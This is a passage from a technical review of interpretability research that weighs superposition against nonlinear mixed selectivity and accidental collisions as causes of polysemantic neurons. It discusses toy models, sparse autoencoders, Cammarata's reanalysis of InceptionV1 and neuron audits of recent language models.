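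To show that *k*² log *n* is enough, Garg and colleagues choose random directions whose overlaps are all smaller than *ε*/*k*, so the interference from *k* active features can't add up to more than *ε*. They also prove that a much narrower layer fails, because some feature must have at least 2*k* others that each shift its reading by more than *ε*/*k*. At least *k* of these shift it the same way, so the error exceeds *ε* when those *k* are all active. This is true even if the readout weights differ from the feature directions.

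A bias and a ReLU do not remove this limit when features are either present or absent. The ReLU never reverses the order of two totals, so it can't separate inputs that no threshold could separate without it. In the one-neuron example, the ReLU improved the estimates when one feature was active, but it could not help when both were.

The nearly quadratic cost comes from requiring every combination to work, including the *k* features that interfere most with a given reading. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only that random directions work with high probability for a combination fixed in advance, which Vompa considers closer to how networks typically operate. Without noise, it is enough that

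*m* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*n*/*δ*),

where *δ* is the acceptable probability of failure. The table compares this formula with the random construction that Garg and colleagues use, for a million features and a tolerance of 0.5.

| Active features | Width for one fixed combination, 99% reliable | Width for every combination |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,530 | 22,100 |
| 20 | 3,060 | 88,400 |

These widths are sufficient, but better constructions might need fewer neurons. Doubling the number of active features doubles the width in one column and quadruples it in the other. In both columns, *n* appears only inside a logarithm, so the number of features can grow exponentially with the width as long as few are active at once.

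The decoder in the toy networks has similar limits. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies whether ReLU(*WᵀWf* + *b*) correctly identifies which features are active. For suitable directions, it succeeds with high probability when up to about *m*/log *n* features are active at random. If it has to succeed for every combination, the limit drops to about √*m*. In one of the paper's examples, 25 neurons represent 50 features, and every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount, positive or negative. The paper's formula guarantees that the decoder correctly identifies any combination of up to three active features, but the paper also gives a combination of six that it identifies correctly.

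### Why the neurons become polysemantic

The particular mixture of features in each neuron has no purpose in the *h* = *Wf* model. If we rotate all five directions of the pentagon by the same angle, both neurons respond to different mixtures, but every overlap, reading and error stays the same. The neurons are polysemantic because two of them have to represent five features. With five neurons, each feature could have its own neuron and there would be no interference. Purely selective neurons could not replace nonlinear mixed selectivity in the same way, because no number of them would let a linear readout solve exclusive-or.

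Rotation does change the result if the neurons have their own ReLU, so Elhage and colleagues also trained such networks, with ten features and five neurons. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron responded to a single feature. When each was active on roughly 20 to 50 percent, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 5 to 8 percent, all five neurons were polysemantic. At 4 percent or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

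A single layer can contain both selective and polysemantic neurons, and changing only the sparsity can change how many there are of each. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each case and showed the one with the smallest error, so a typical network may look less orderly. They also point out a significant weakness of this model, which is that the ReLU in the hidden layer does nothing useful because the task is only to store and recover features.

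### When features are often active together

Superposition fails when many features are common and independent. In the one-neuron example, the ReLU readout explains a share of the variance equal to 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of inputs on which each feature is active. This share is 0.95 when *p* is 5 percent. When *p* is 50 percent, as with two balanced task variables, it is 0, so the readout does no better than always guessing the average.

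Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same problem with colours. Suppose two neurons represent red, green and blue as three arrows 120 degrees apart. Each overlap is −0.5, so the ReLU perfectly recovers any colour that appears alone, without a bias. But salmon, which is full-strength red with green and blue at two-thirds strength, produces the same activity as red alone at one-third strength. White, with all three at full strength, produces no activity, the same as black. If at most two of the three are present, every mixture has its own activity vector.

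Features that often occur together cause fewer problems if they do so predictably. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together, the networks placed the two directions in a pair at right angles if there was room and side by side otherwise. With even less room, the networks merged each pair into one direction, which records that both features are present but loses the difference in their strengths.

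Interference between related features can help. Prieto and colleagues trained networks to store which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. In narrow layers, and in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, words with related meanings clustered together. In one network, the twelve months formed a circle, and "Christmas" lay in the direction of "December". When a passage contains "December", the reading for "Christmas" therefore rises, which is usually right because the words tend to appear together. If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" cancel out. This arrangement helps less with unusual combinations, such as Vompa's example of "Christmas in July", because the decoder has to recover "Christmas" without support from "December".

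## Is superposition the reason neurons in trained networks respond to several features?

Small networks trained on artificial data develop superposition when they have sparse features and few neurons, but neurons in networks trained on photographs or text could be polysemantic for other reasons. For several years, much of the interpretability field thought superposition was the reason in those networks too. The evidence was one neuron and one circuit in the image network InceptionV1 and, later, the success of sparse autoencoders. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped present the neuron and the circuit argued that the field had misread both.

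### One neuron and one circuit

The neuron, unit 55 in a layer called 4e, responds to cat faces and car fronts. Olah and colleagues could find nothing that the two had in common. The reasoning, as given in the Effective Altruism Forum explainer *what are polysemantic neurons*, is that if the neuron detected a shared quality such as sleekness, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should excite it too. Researchers who ran this kind of test on such neurons found that only cats and cars excited them.

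The neuron alone doesn't explain the mixture, but the circuit seemed to. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, its signal spreads over a set of neurons that mostly seem to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a way to save space. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, so a particular combination of dog neurons could represent a car, and a later neuron could read that combination. In the terms of the previous section, the car feature would have its own direction, overlapping with those of several dog features.

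Nick Cammarata found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the only circuit of its kind in *Zoom In*, and knows of none published since.

### More interpretable directions than neurons

Sparse autoencoders provided much broader evidence. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer, the part of a transformer that contains its neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion of the layer's activity vectors. Each autoencoder computed the strength of each learned feature with a weighted sum and a ReLU. Training penalised errors in the rebuilt activity vector. It also penalised the total strength of the features, which kept most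 of them inactive at any one time.

Many of the learned features responded to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. A human rater scored neurons and features on a scale up to 14. The typical feature got 12, while the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

The method also worked on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on it with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. Changing a feature's strength changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the feature's apparent meaning. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token, which is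 the kind of sparsity superposition needs.

Of the 34 million features, 65 percent never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so they shouldn't all be counted as discoveries. The share was 35 percent in the middle-sized autoencoder and 2 percent in the smallest. That still leaves roughly 12 million, 2.7 million and 1 million live features, from the largest autoencoder to the smallest. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width, but language models at the time had widths in the thousands or tens of thousands.

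However, these features came from the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The stream's axes are not neurons, and nothing encourages features to line up with them. The Claude results are therefore good evidence that the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, but they do little to explain why an MLP neuron responds to several features.

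### What a successful autoencoder doesn't prove

We can't count a network's features by counting an autoencoder's, because the researcher chooses how many the autoencoder has. Bricken and colleagues used anything from 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons, and larger autoencoders often split one feature into several more specific ones. A feature for cars might become separate features for taxis, trucks and racing cars. The network may use all of these distinctions, or the autoencoder may have divided up a single continuous response.

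A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lists several further failures, including duplicate features and features that change with the random seed. The dependence on the seed is a particular problem because, if the learned directions were properties of the network, two autoencoders trained on the same activity from different random starting points should find the same ones.

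In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) asked how much the learned directions matter. They built artificial data from known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them while explaining 71 percent of the variance. They then compared ordinary autoencoders for real language models with versions in which they had fixed part of each one at random values. In some versions, the feature directions stayed at or near their random starting values, so training mostly adjusted when each direction was used.

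| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Randomised versions |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one of the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

An autoencoder with nearly random directions can learn to activate a feature on a coherent set of inputs. A rater who looks only at those inputs will find the feature easy to interpret, whether or not the network uses its direction. High interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that the network stores features along the autoencoder's directions.

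This result doesn't count against superposition either. In the artificial data, the autoencoder missed most of the features known to be there, so a network could also contain many superposed features that current autoencoders describe badly. The randomised versions do undermine the inference that the interpretable directions an autoencoder finds are the features the neurons were sharing. Steering experiments like those on Claude avoid part of this problem because they test a direction's effect on behaviour, but in the last row of the table the randomised versions did equally well on a test of that kind.

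### Collisions with neurons to spare

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues show that two unrelated features can end up sharing a neuron by accident, rather than because the network ran out of neurons.

Their basic setup resembles the toy networks of the previous section, except that there are more neurons than features and each input contains just one feature. Training also penalises the total activity of the neurons (L1 regularisation). At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron.

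Training strengthens a feature's weights in proportion to their size, but the penalty subtracts the same amount from each. Suppose one step adds 10 percent to every weight and then subtracts 0.008. A weight of 0.10 grows to 0.102, while a weight of 0.06 shrinks to 0.058. The gap widens with each step until the feature has only one neuron left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight for it.

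One neuron can come to represent two features. If their weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training tends to move one of them to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the interference, as in the previous section, so there is no pressure to separate them.

With *n* features and *m* neurons, any two features have a 1 in *m* chance of starting with the same favourite neuron, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of lasting collisions is therefore about

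*n*(*n* − 1) / (4*m*).

For 100 features in 1,000 neurons, the formula gives about 2.5 collisions. With 10,000 neurons, the chance of a collision is roughly one in four. If a large layer has half as many features as neurons, the formula gives one collision for every 16 neurons, or about 6 percent. This is at best a rough guide for a real network, whose features appear together and whose training doesn't follow such simple rules. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also lead to collisions, so the effect doesn't depend on this particular penalty. They present these collisions as a second origin of polysemantic neurons that can operate alongside superposition.

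Two features can share a neuron by accident or because the network had too few neurons to separate them. We can't tell which by inspecting the neuron, because in both cases the features point in opposite directions along the same axis. We also need to know whether the network had enough neurons to represent them separately.

### Features that don't follow the neurons

The L1 penalty also favors representing each feature with a single neuron. Lecomte points out in an online discussion that without the penalty, every neuron in this model would carry some weight for every feature, and the whole code could rotate freely. Individual neurons would then have no special meaning, so only the angles between features would matter.

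The rotated layer that Shi and colleagues describe needs negative activity, which ordinary ReLU neurons can't produce, but such neurons can still mix features without superposition. Suppose feature 1 adds activity of (2, 1) to two neurons and feature 2 adds (1, 2). Then

*h*₁ = 2*f*₁ + *f*₂ and *h*₂ = *f*₁ + 2*f*₂.

Both neurons respond to both features, but a linear readout recovers feature 1 exactly as (2*h*₁ − *h*₂)/3 and feature 2 as (2*h*₂ − *h*₁)/3. There are as many neurons as features, so mixing the features does not reduce the number of neurons needed.

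Each neuron's nonlinearity creates some pressure for features to line up with the axes, but sparsity helps explain why training can leave them misaligned. Sparsity reduces the errors caused by superposition, and it may do the same for misalignment, because misaligned features may cause errors mainly when they occur together. If two independent features each appear in 1 percent of inputs, only about one in 200 of the inputs that contain either feature contains both. The pressure to align them is then weak, and random variation in training or an unrelated penalty can easily outweigh it.

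If neurons were polysemantic only because features are rotated relative to the neurons, an autoencoder with as many features as neurons would be enough to recover them all. Larger autoencoders do find more features, but they also split existing ones, so the extra features aren't conclusive evidence of superposition.

### When one active neuron is still polysemantic

Bricken and colleagues also tried to build a language model without superposition. In the most extreme version, only one neuron in the layer could be active at a time, so features couldn't be stored as combinations of active neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

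A network can predict better when a neuron responds to two features instead of one. Suppose the data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each is followed by a different word. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's word with certainty, but when the neuron is off it can do no better than give each of the other three words a probability of 1/3. The average loss, which is the mean negative log of the probability given to the correct word, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

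The polysemantic neuron is better because it divides the possibilities more evenly. The network can't recover A and B separately from it, so this is not superposition as Shi and colleagues define it. Bricken and colleagues concluded that language models will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly, and they stopped trying to prevent polysemantic neurons through sparse activity alone.

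### Codes that are not sums of directions

Superposition assumes that features combine by addition, but a network might represent things in another way. Ten neurons that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, enough to give each of 1,024 memorised items its own code. Each neuron would be on for about half of the items, and those items would have no common theme. We could describe each item as a feature with its own direction, but ten binary digits would be a simpler description, and adding two items' codes wouldn't represent both items.

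Nobody has shown that large networks store much information like this, but Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives a reason to doubt that activity always behaves as a sum of features. The experiments used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour. If directions correspond to features, adding more of one vector should strengthen the same behaviour. Hewitt instead found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

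These vectors came from a deliberate search for strange cases, so they don't show how often a model's own activity works this way. Linear readouts and ordinary steering succeed often enough that the additive picture can't be badly wrong everywhere. But a neuron that is part of a nonlinear code would look polysemantic to anyone searching for one feature per direction, and giving the network more neurons might not change that.

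### Misleading examples

Researchers usually decide what a neuron responds to by looking at the inputs that excite it most. This method can make a neuron appear to respond to several unrelated features, or hide that it does. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), cited in Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that the sentences that most excited a neuron in the language model BERT could share an obvious theme in one collection of text and a quite different theme in another. Each collection covers only a small part of the language, so its strongest examples give a partial view of the neuron.

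A researcher might therefore find that a neuron has a single clear meaning in one dataset, while another who uses two datasets finds two unrelated features. Neither would know whether a wider range of text would show what the features have in common. The result also depends on what the researcher looks for. Someone who sorts passages by subject might conclude that a neuron responds to both lenders and rivers, and miss that all the passages contain the word "bank".

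Images that an algorithm generates to excite a neuron have their own biases, and these are central to Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1.

### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata describes *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* as an informal essay and a working hypothesis. The essay argues that the original examples of superposition were mistakes, and that InceptionV1 seemed disorganised because of flaws in its architecture and in the tools for studying it.

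*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes the new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata's team constrained the image-generating algorithm to follow the way real photographs excite the neuron, and looked at what suppresses it most. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, V-shaped sprays from fireboats and the fronts of cars excite it, while round objects suppress it. By this account, the earlier images contained whiskers and fur because the network's training set has so many animals that the algorithm drifted towards them.

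This evidence meets the standard set by the sleekness test, because new objects that share the proposed quality excite the neuron. Almost any two objects have some outline in common, so the reading would be even more convincing if it predicted how strongly the neuron responds to V shapes that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

The dog neurons in the car circuit also have a new interpretation. 高 reports that Cammarata's team traced the signals, cut connections, and found that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. Later neurons that classify dogs and later neurons that classify cars both use this information. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the special combination that was supposed to mean "car". This matters more than the new label, because a hidden feature is of no use to a network that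 never recovers it. If no neuron reads it out, the circuit is no longer an example of superposition, whatever its neurons detect.

### Changing the size of the network

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. The network size and training data stayed the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent of those in the retrained network's last layer were. If the same number of neurons is enough after the change, a lack of neurons can't explain why the original ones were hard to interpret.

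Versions of the new network across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had different neurons for particular kinds. In a more extreme reduction, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons still had clear meanings, and one that responded to curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

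These small networks didn't pack unrelated features together, which counts against a simple version of superposition but not necessarily against the toy models. When Elhage and colleagues gave their networks very little room and pairs of features that always occurred together, the networks merged each pair into one direction. Curves at neighbouring angles are closely related, so a toy network might merge them too. The results count most strongly against superposition where the squeezed features were sparse and unrelated, and a layer of curve detectors isn't the best place to find such features.

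Cammarata's alternative, which the essay calls recursive generalisation, is that a neuron extends its response during training from one thing to a related thing, and then from that to something else. One neuron in a language model first detected the sound "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sound. The first and last steps look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the middle one. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least interpretable neurons, they were also extending their responses to related things.

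In the standard account of superposition, features share a neuron because they rarely occur together and so seldom interfere. Cammarata's explanation is instead that they share a neuron because they are related. Related features often occur together, so putting them in the same neuron would be a poor choice if the only aim were to avoid interference. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks in superposition can also place related words close together, because interference between them is sometimes helpful. Finding related features in one neuron therefore doesn't rule out superposition.

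### Nine neurons in ten?

Cammarata's figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activity, and the audits treat each sign as a separate "pole". About 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

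These percentages depend on several choices, which a note in the essay explains. One is how weak a response has to be before the researcher ignores it. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to campaign hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting these responses makes a neuron seem less specific. Another choice is what to count as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to respond to unrelated things until the researchers realised that it often fired when the next word was "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only earlier text. In some small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of strong responses were not arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata once removed the overall score from the essay, but restored it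 because early readers wanted at least a rough number.

The 90 percent figure can't be compared directly with the much lower figure from earlier work. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. That measure was based on how well a short description predicted a neuron's activity, including its weaker activity, while the new audit is based on whether a neuron has one main job. The models and tools also differ.

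*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* makes a similar point about the whole field. Researchers may call a neuron monosemantic because it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects a concept, has a short description, or plays one causal role, or because they can't divide it into smaller parts. The same neuron can meet one of these standards and fail another.

Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires in connection with both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", so it has a single function when judged by its output. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They identified the concepts with a tool called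 the J-lens, so this result depends on how well the J-lens detects the weaker parts of a neuron's output.

### Follow-up work and replies

A month after the essay, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped each neuron's firings in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by the connections involved. Most neurons had only one group, or one with far more influence than the rest. Their claim is more cautious than the essay's title, since they also describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. One such neuron responds mainly to Colorado but, rarely, to tornadoes. Whether those two uses are unrelated is debatable, since "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado".

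The researchers used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish text that would make the neuron fire from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions any particular subject, and a description of only the neuron's main function could pass it. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. For strong activity only, this repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

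Weak activity seems to matter less. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 percent of activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. We would expect a larger rise if the model stored many important features in faint patterns across thousands of neurons. But a 2.9 percent rise is not negligible, and it could hide a complete failure on rare features, which contribute little to the average loss.

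inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that this result came from one model. That model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Tigges and colleagues left one group, which is always active, untouched. If we count it, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, compared with the 7.8 percent they reported. The reply then measures how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

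These numbers show that large models are harder to study neuron by neuron than the percentages suggest. A token may need more neurons simply because a larger model represents more about it, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the neurons are in superposition. The reply doesn't test the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job, though a planned labelling study will.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model but not among its neurons, because superposition everywhere would produce too much interference and the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons across 32 layers all write to a residual stream only 4,096 numbers wide. Linsefors also cites evidence from splitting a model's weights into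 parts, where the MLP layers had fewer active parts than neurons.

Researchers at Anthropic still treat superposition as a cause of polysemantic neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from that assumption in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, but they study a problem in the residual stream. Because many features pass through this narrow stream, a feature in one layer can appear strongly connected to a later feature with which it never interacts. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer to find such connections and measure whether they affect its predictions.

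### How much polysemanticity does superposition cause?

Nobody has measured what share of this mixing is due to superposition. To attribute a neuron's mixing to superposition, we would need to show that the network can recover the separate features and that it mixed them because it had more features than neurons. No one appears to have shown both for a strongly polysemantic neuron in a large trained network. The car circuit was the best-known attempt, and one of its discoverers has now withdrawn it. The firmly demonstrated share is therefore close to zero, although the real share could be much larger.

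Cammarata's audit suggests a limit on how many strong responses superposition could explain in one recent model. If about 97 percent of poles have one job or two related ones, a few percent at most could respond to unrelated features. Superposition is only one possible explanation for those, since they could also include accidental collisions, effects of rotation and neurons that nobody has yet understood. The limit depends on the judgement that the jobs are related, and it doesn't apply to InceptionV1 or the small language model of 2023, where far more neurons were hard to interpret.

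Superposition may well account for more of the weak responses, even if the neurons themselves are not in superposition. A neuron that reads one direction of a crowded residual stream also picks up interference from every other active feature. Using the formula from the previous section, 300 equally strong features with random directions in a stream 10,000 wide would produce interference about 17 percent as strong as a real signal. Some of that interference could exceed the neuron's threshold and produce faint responses to unrelated features, which audits of a neuron's main function leave out.

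## Which measurements would tell the two explanations apart?

A list of the features that excite a neuron doesn't tell us why it responds to all of them. To find out, we have to examine the rest of the population, the inputs, and the downstream neurons, about which nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition make different predictions. The table lists seven such measurements. Its entries follow from the simplest versions of the two models, and nobody appears to have tested all of them on one population.

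| Measurement | Nonlinear mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Fewer task variables than neurons | More recoverable features than neurons |
| Dimensionality | Higher than additive neurons allow for that number of variables | Lower than the number of features |
| How often features that share a neuron occur together | Often | Rarely |
| Share of inputs that activate a neuron | For a neuron that detects a pair, proportional to the square of the features' frequency | Roughly proportional to the features' frequency |
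| Readout | Linear, even for combinations | Nonlinear for accurate feature strengths |
| Interaction terms | Large, and a downstream unit uses them | None without a threshold, and errors on rare inputs with one |
| Widening the layer | Interactions that the task needs remain | Features move to separate neurons |

### Counting features and dimensions

Superposition requires more features than neurons, while nonlinear mixing works best when neurons are plentiful. The picture-memory experiment had three task variables and 237 recorded neurons. This doesn't rule out superposition in the prefrontal cortex, because the same neurons may represent thousands of other features that the experiment didn't vary. A count supports superposition only if researchers can list more features than there are neurons and recover each feature from the neurons' activity.

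Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlapping feature directions and accurate recovery, but two features in a layer of two neurons can also meet both criteria. They therefore also measure the packing degree, which is the number of recoverable features per neuron. Only a value above 1 shows that a layer holds more features than it has neurons. The value depends on the decoder. When two rare features share one neuron, the packing degree is 2 with a ReLU decoder. A linear decoder recovers exactly half of each feature's variance, so the packing degree is 0 if a feature counts as recoverable only above half.

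Studies of real language models usually don't include such a count. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Gurnee and others, who found neurons in early layers that responded to a particular compound word and also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activity of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they examined. This looks like a feature spread over several shared neurons, and Gurnee's team interpreted it that way, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

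The dimensionality of neural activity is higher than the number of features under nonlinear mixed selectivity and lower under superposition. Nonlinear mixing raises it above the additive limit, which is four dimensions for three binary variables, counting the baseline. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, and the activity of *m* neurons can't span more than *m* dimensions.

However, the shortfall appears only if the inputs vary all the features. If an experimenter presents three features from a layer in superposition in all eight combinations, additive neurons will produce four dimensions, as they would in any other additive layer. A small experiment can therefore reveal nonlinear mixing but is unlikely to reveal superposition.

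The dimensionality of the activity doesn't depend on which variables we choose, but a neuron's label does, as with the neuron that responds to praise. Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both the size of a reward and its probability, but can also be described as responding to value alone. Suppose it fires in proportion to size times probability, with sizes of 1 and 2 and probabilities of 0.5 and 1. Its four responses are 0.5, 1, 1 and 2, so the interaction term is 0.5. But in a population of such neurons, the responses to all four conditions lie on a single line, which has fewer dimensions than additive neurons could produce from the same two variables. Dimensionality is therefore a useful check on a diagnosis made from single neurons.

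### Which features share a neuron

Rare, independent features seldom occur together, so they are good candidates to share a neuron in superposition, and a neuron that detects their combination would rarely be active. In a balanced experiment, the features often occur together, so sharing a neuron would cause frequent errors and a neuron that detects the combination would be useful.

We can test this by comparing how often features occur together in pairs that share a neuron and in pairs that don't. The comparison should also include how strong the features are. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) argues that the harm from interference depends on how often both concepts are active and how strongly, as well as on the angle between their directions. If features that share a neuron occur together less often than other pairs do, this favours superposition. The opposite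 result is harder to interpret because, as the word-storage experiments showed, networks in superposition sometimes place related features close together.

The share of inputs that activate a neuron is a weak test by itself. A neuron that fires for any of ten independent features, each present on 1 percent of inputs, is active on about 9.6 percent of inputs (1 − 0.99¹⁰). That is close to the 10 percent that worked best in the model of randomly connected mixed neurons.

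A more informative test is to change how common the features are and measure how often the neuron fires. If two independent features each go from 1 to 2 percent of inputs, a neuron that fires for either one goes from firing on 1.99 percent of inputs to 3.96 percent, almost double. A neuron that fires only for the combination goes from 0.01 to 0.04 percent, four times as much.

### What a readout can recover

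Neurons in superposition are additive if they have no threshold, so a linear decoder can't compute the exclusive-or of any two features, though it may detect each one reliably. If the neurons mix features nonlinearly, a linear decoder can do both. A researcher could train both linear and nonlinear decoders to read out individual features and their exclusive-or. If the nonlinear decoder is much better at estimating the strength of individual features, we have reason to suspect superposition. If it is better only at the exclusive-or, we learn little, because a nonlinear decoder can compute the exclusive-or from additive activity.

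Decoding the exclusive-or with a linear readout doesn't show that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Hänni and others on layers of ReLU neurons with suitable random weights. When few features are active at once, a linear readout of such a layer can recover the AND of every pair of features, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. These layers weren't trained to combine features. A linear readout might also find thousands of combinations in a trained layer, including many that no later neuron uses.

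### Thresholds create interactions too

Finding interaction terms in a neuron's responses is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Nonlinear mixing depends on these terms and the additive model of superposition has none, but most neurons have a threshold, which gives neurons in superposition interaction terms as well.

In the earlier example, one neuron stores two features as *f*₁ − *f*₂. A downstream cell reads the first feature as ReLU(*f*₁ − *f*₂), so it fires only when feature 1 is present without feature 2. A cell in an animal's brain that had to signal a picture (*a*) unless a rule told the animal to ignore it (*b*) would need to respond in the same way, firing only when *a* is present without *b*.

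| First feature or picture (*a*) | Second feature or rule (*b*) | Response of either cell | Correct answer to "is the first feature present?" | Correct answer to "is there a picture to act on?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both cells have an interaction term of 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the standard regression would classify both as having nonlinear mixed selectivity. In the first cell, the interaction is an error, because the cell misses feature 1 whenever feature 2 is also present. This has little effect on the network's performance, since it happens on only one input in 10,000 if each feature is independently present on 1 percent of inputs. In the second cell, the silence in the last row is the signal that stops the animal from acting, and the animal may need it on a quarter of all trials.

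The interaction is −1 in both cases, so its size can't separate them. We need to test whether a downstream unit uses the interaction. Suppose we remove it by changing the response in the last row to the value that the separate effects predict, 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and leave everything downstream as it was. The first cell now signals feature 1 correctly on every input, but the second cell's response now makes the animal act on a picture it should ignore.

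In a large population, changing one neuron may have too little effect to measure, so a researcher would have to remove the interactions from many neurons at once. The researcher should also separately check the inputs on which the features occur together, because a change in either direction that affects one input in 10,000 would barely alter an average over natural data.

### One neuron, two diagnoses

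The way researchers choose inputs can change the diagnosis even when the neuron stays the same. Consider a neuron that fires at 1 when exactly one of two independent features is present and is otherwise silent. Its response is

*r* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*.

Let each feature be present on a fraction *p* of inputs. Write *A* = *a* − *p* and *B* = *b* − *p* for the deviations from the average, each of which has variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). Substituting these gives

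*r* = 2*v* + (1 − 2*p*)(*A* + *B*) − 2*AB*.

The first term is constant. The second contains the separate effects of the two features, and the third is the interaction. These parts are uncorrelated when the features are independent, so their variances add up:

- separate effects: 2(1 − 2*p*)²*v*
- interaction: 4*v*²

When each feature is present on half of inputs, *p* is 0.5 and *v* is 0.25. The separate effects contribute 2 × 0² × 0.25 = 0, and the interaction contributes 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is all of the variance. When each feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, *v* is 0.0099. The separate effects contribute 2 × 0.98² × 0.0099 = 0.01902, and the interaction contributes 4 × 0.0099² = 0.00039. The interaction therefore accounts for 0.00039 / 0.01941, or about 2 percent, of the variance.

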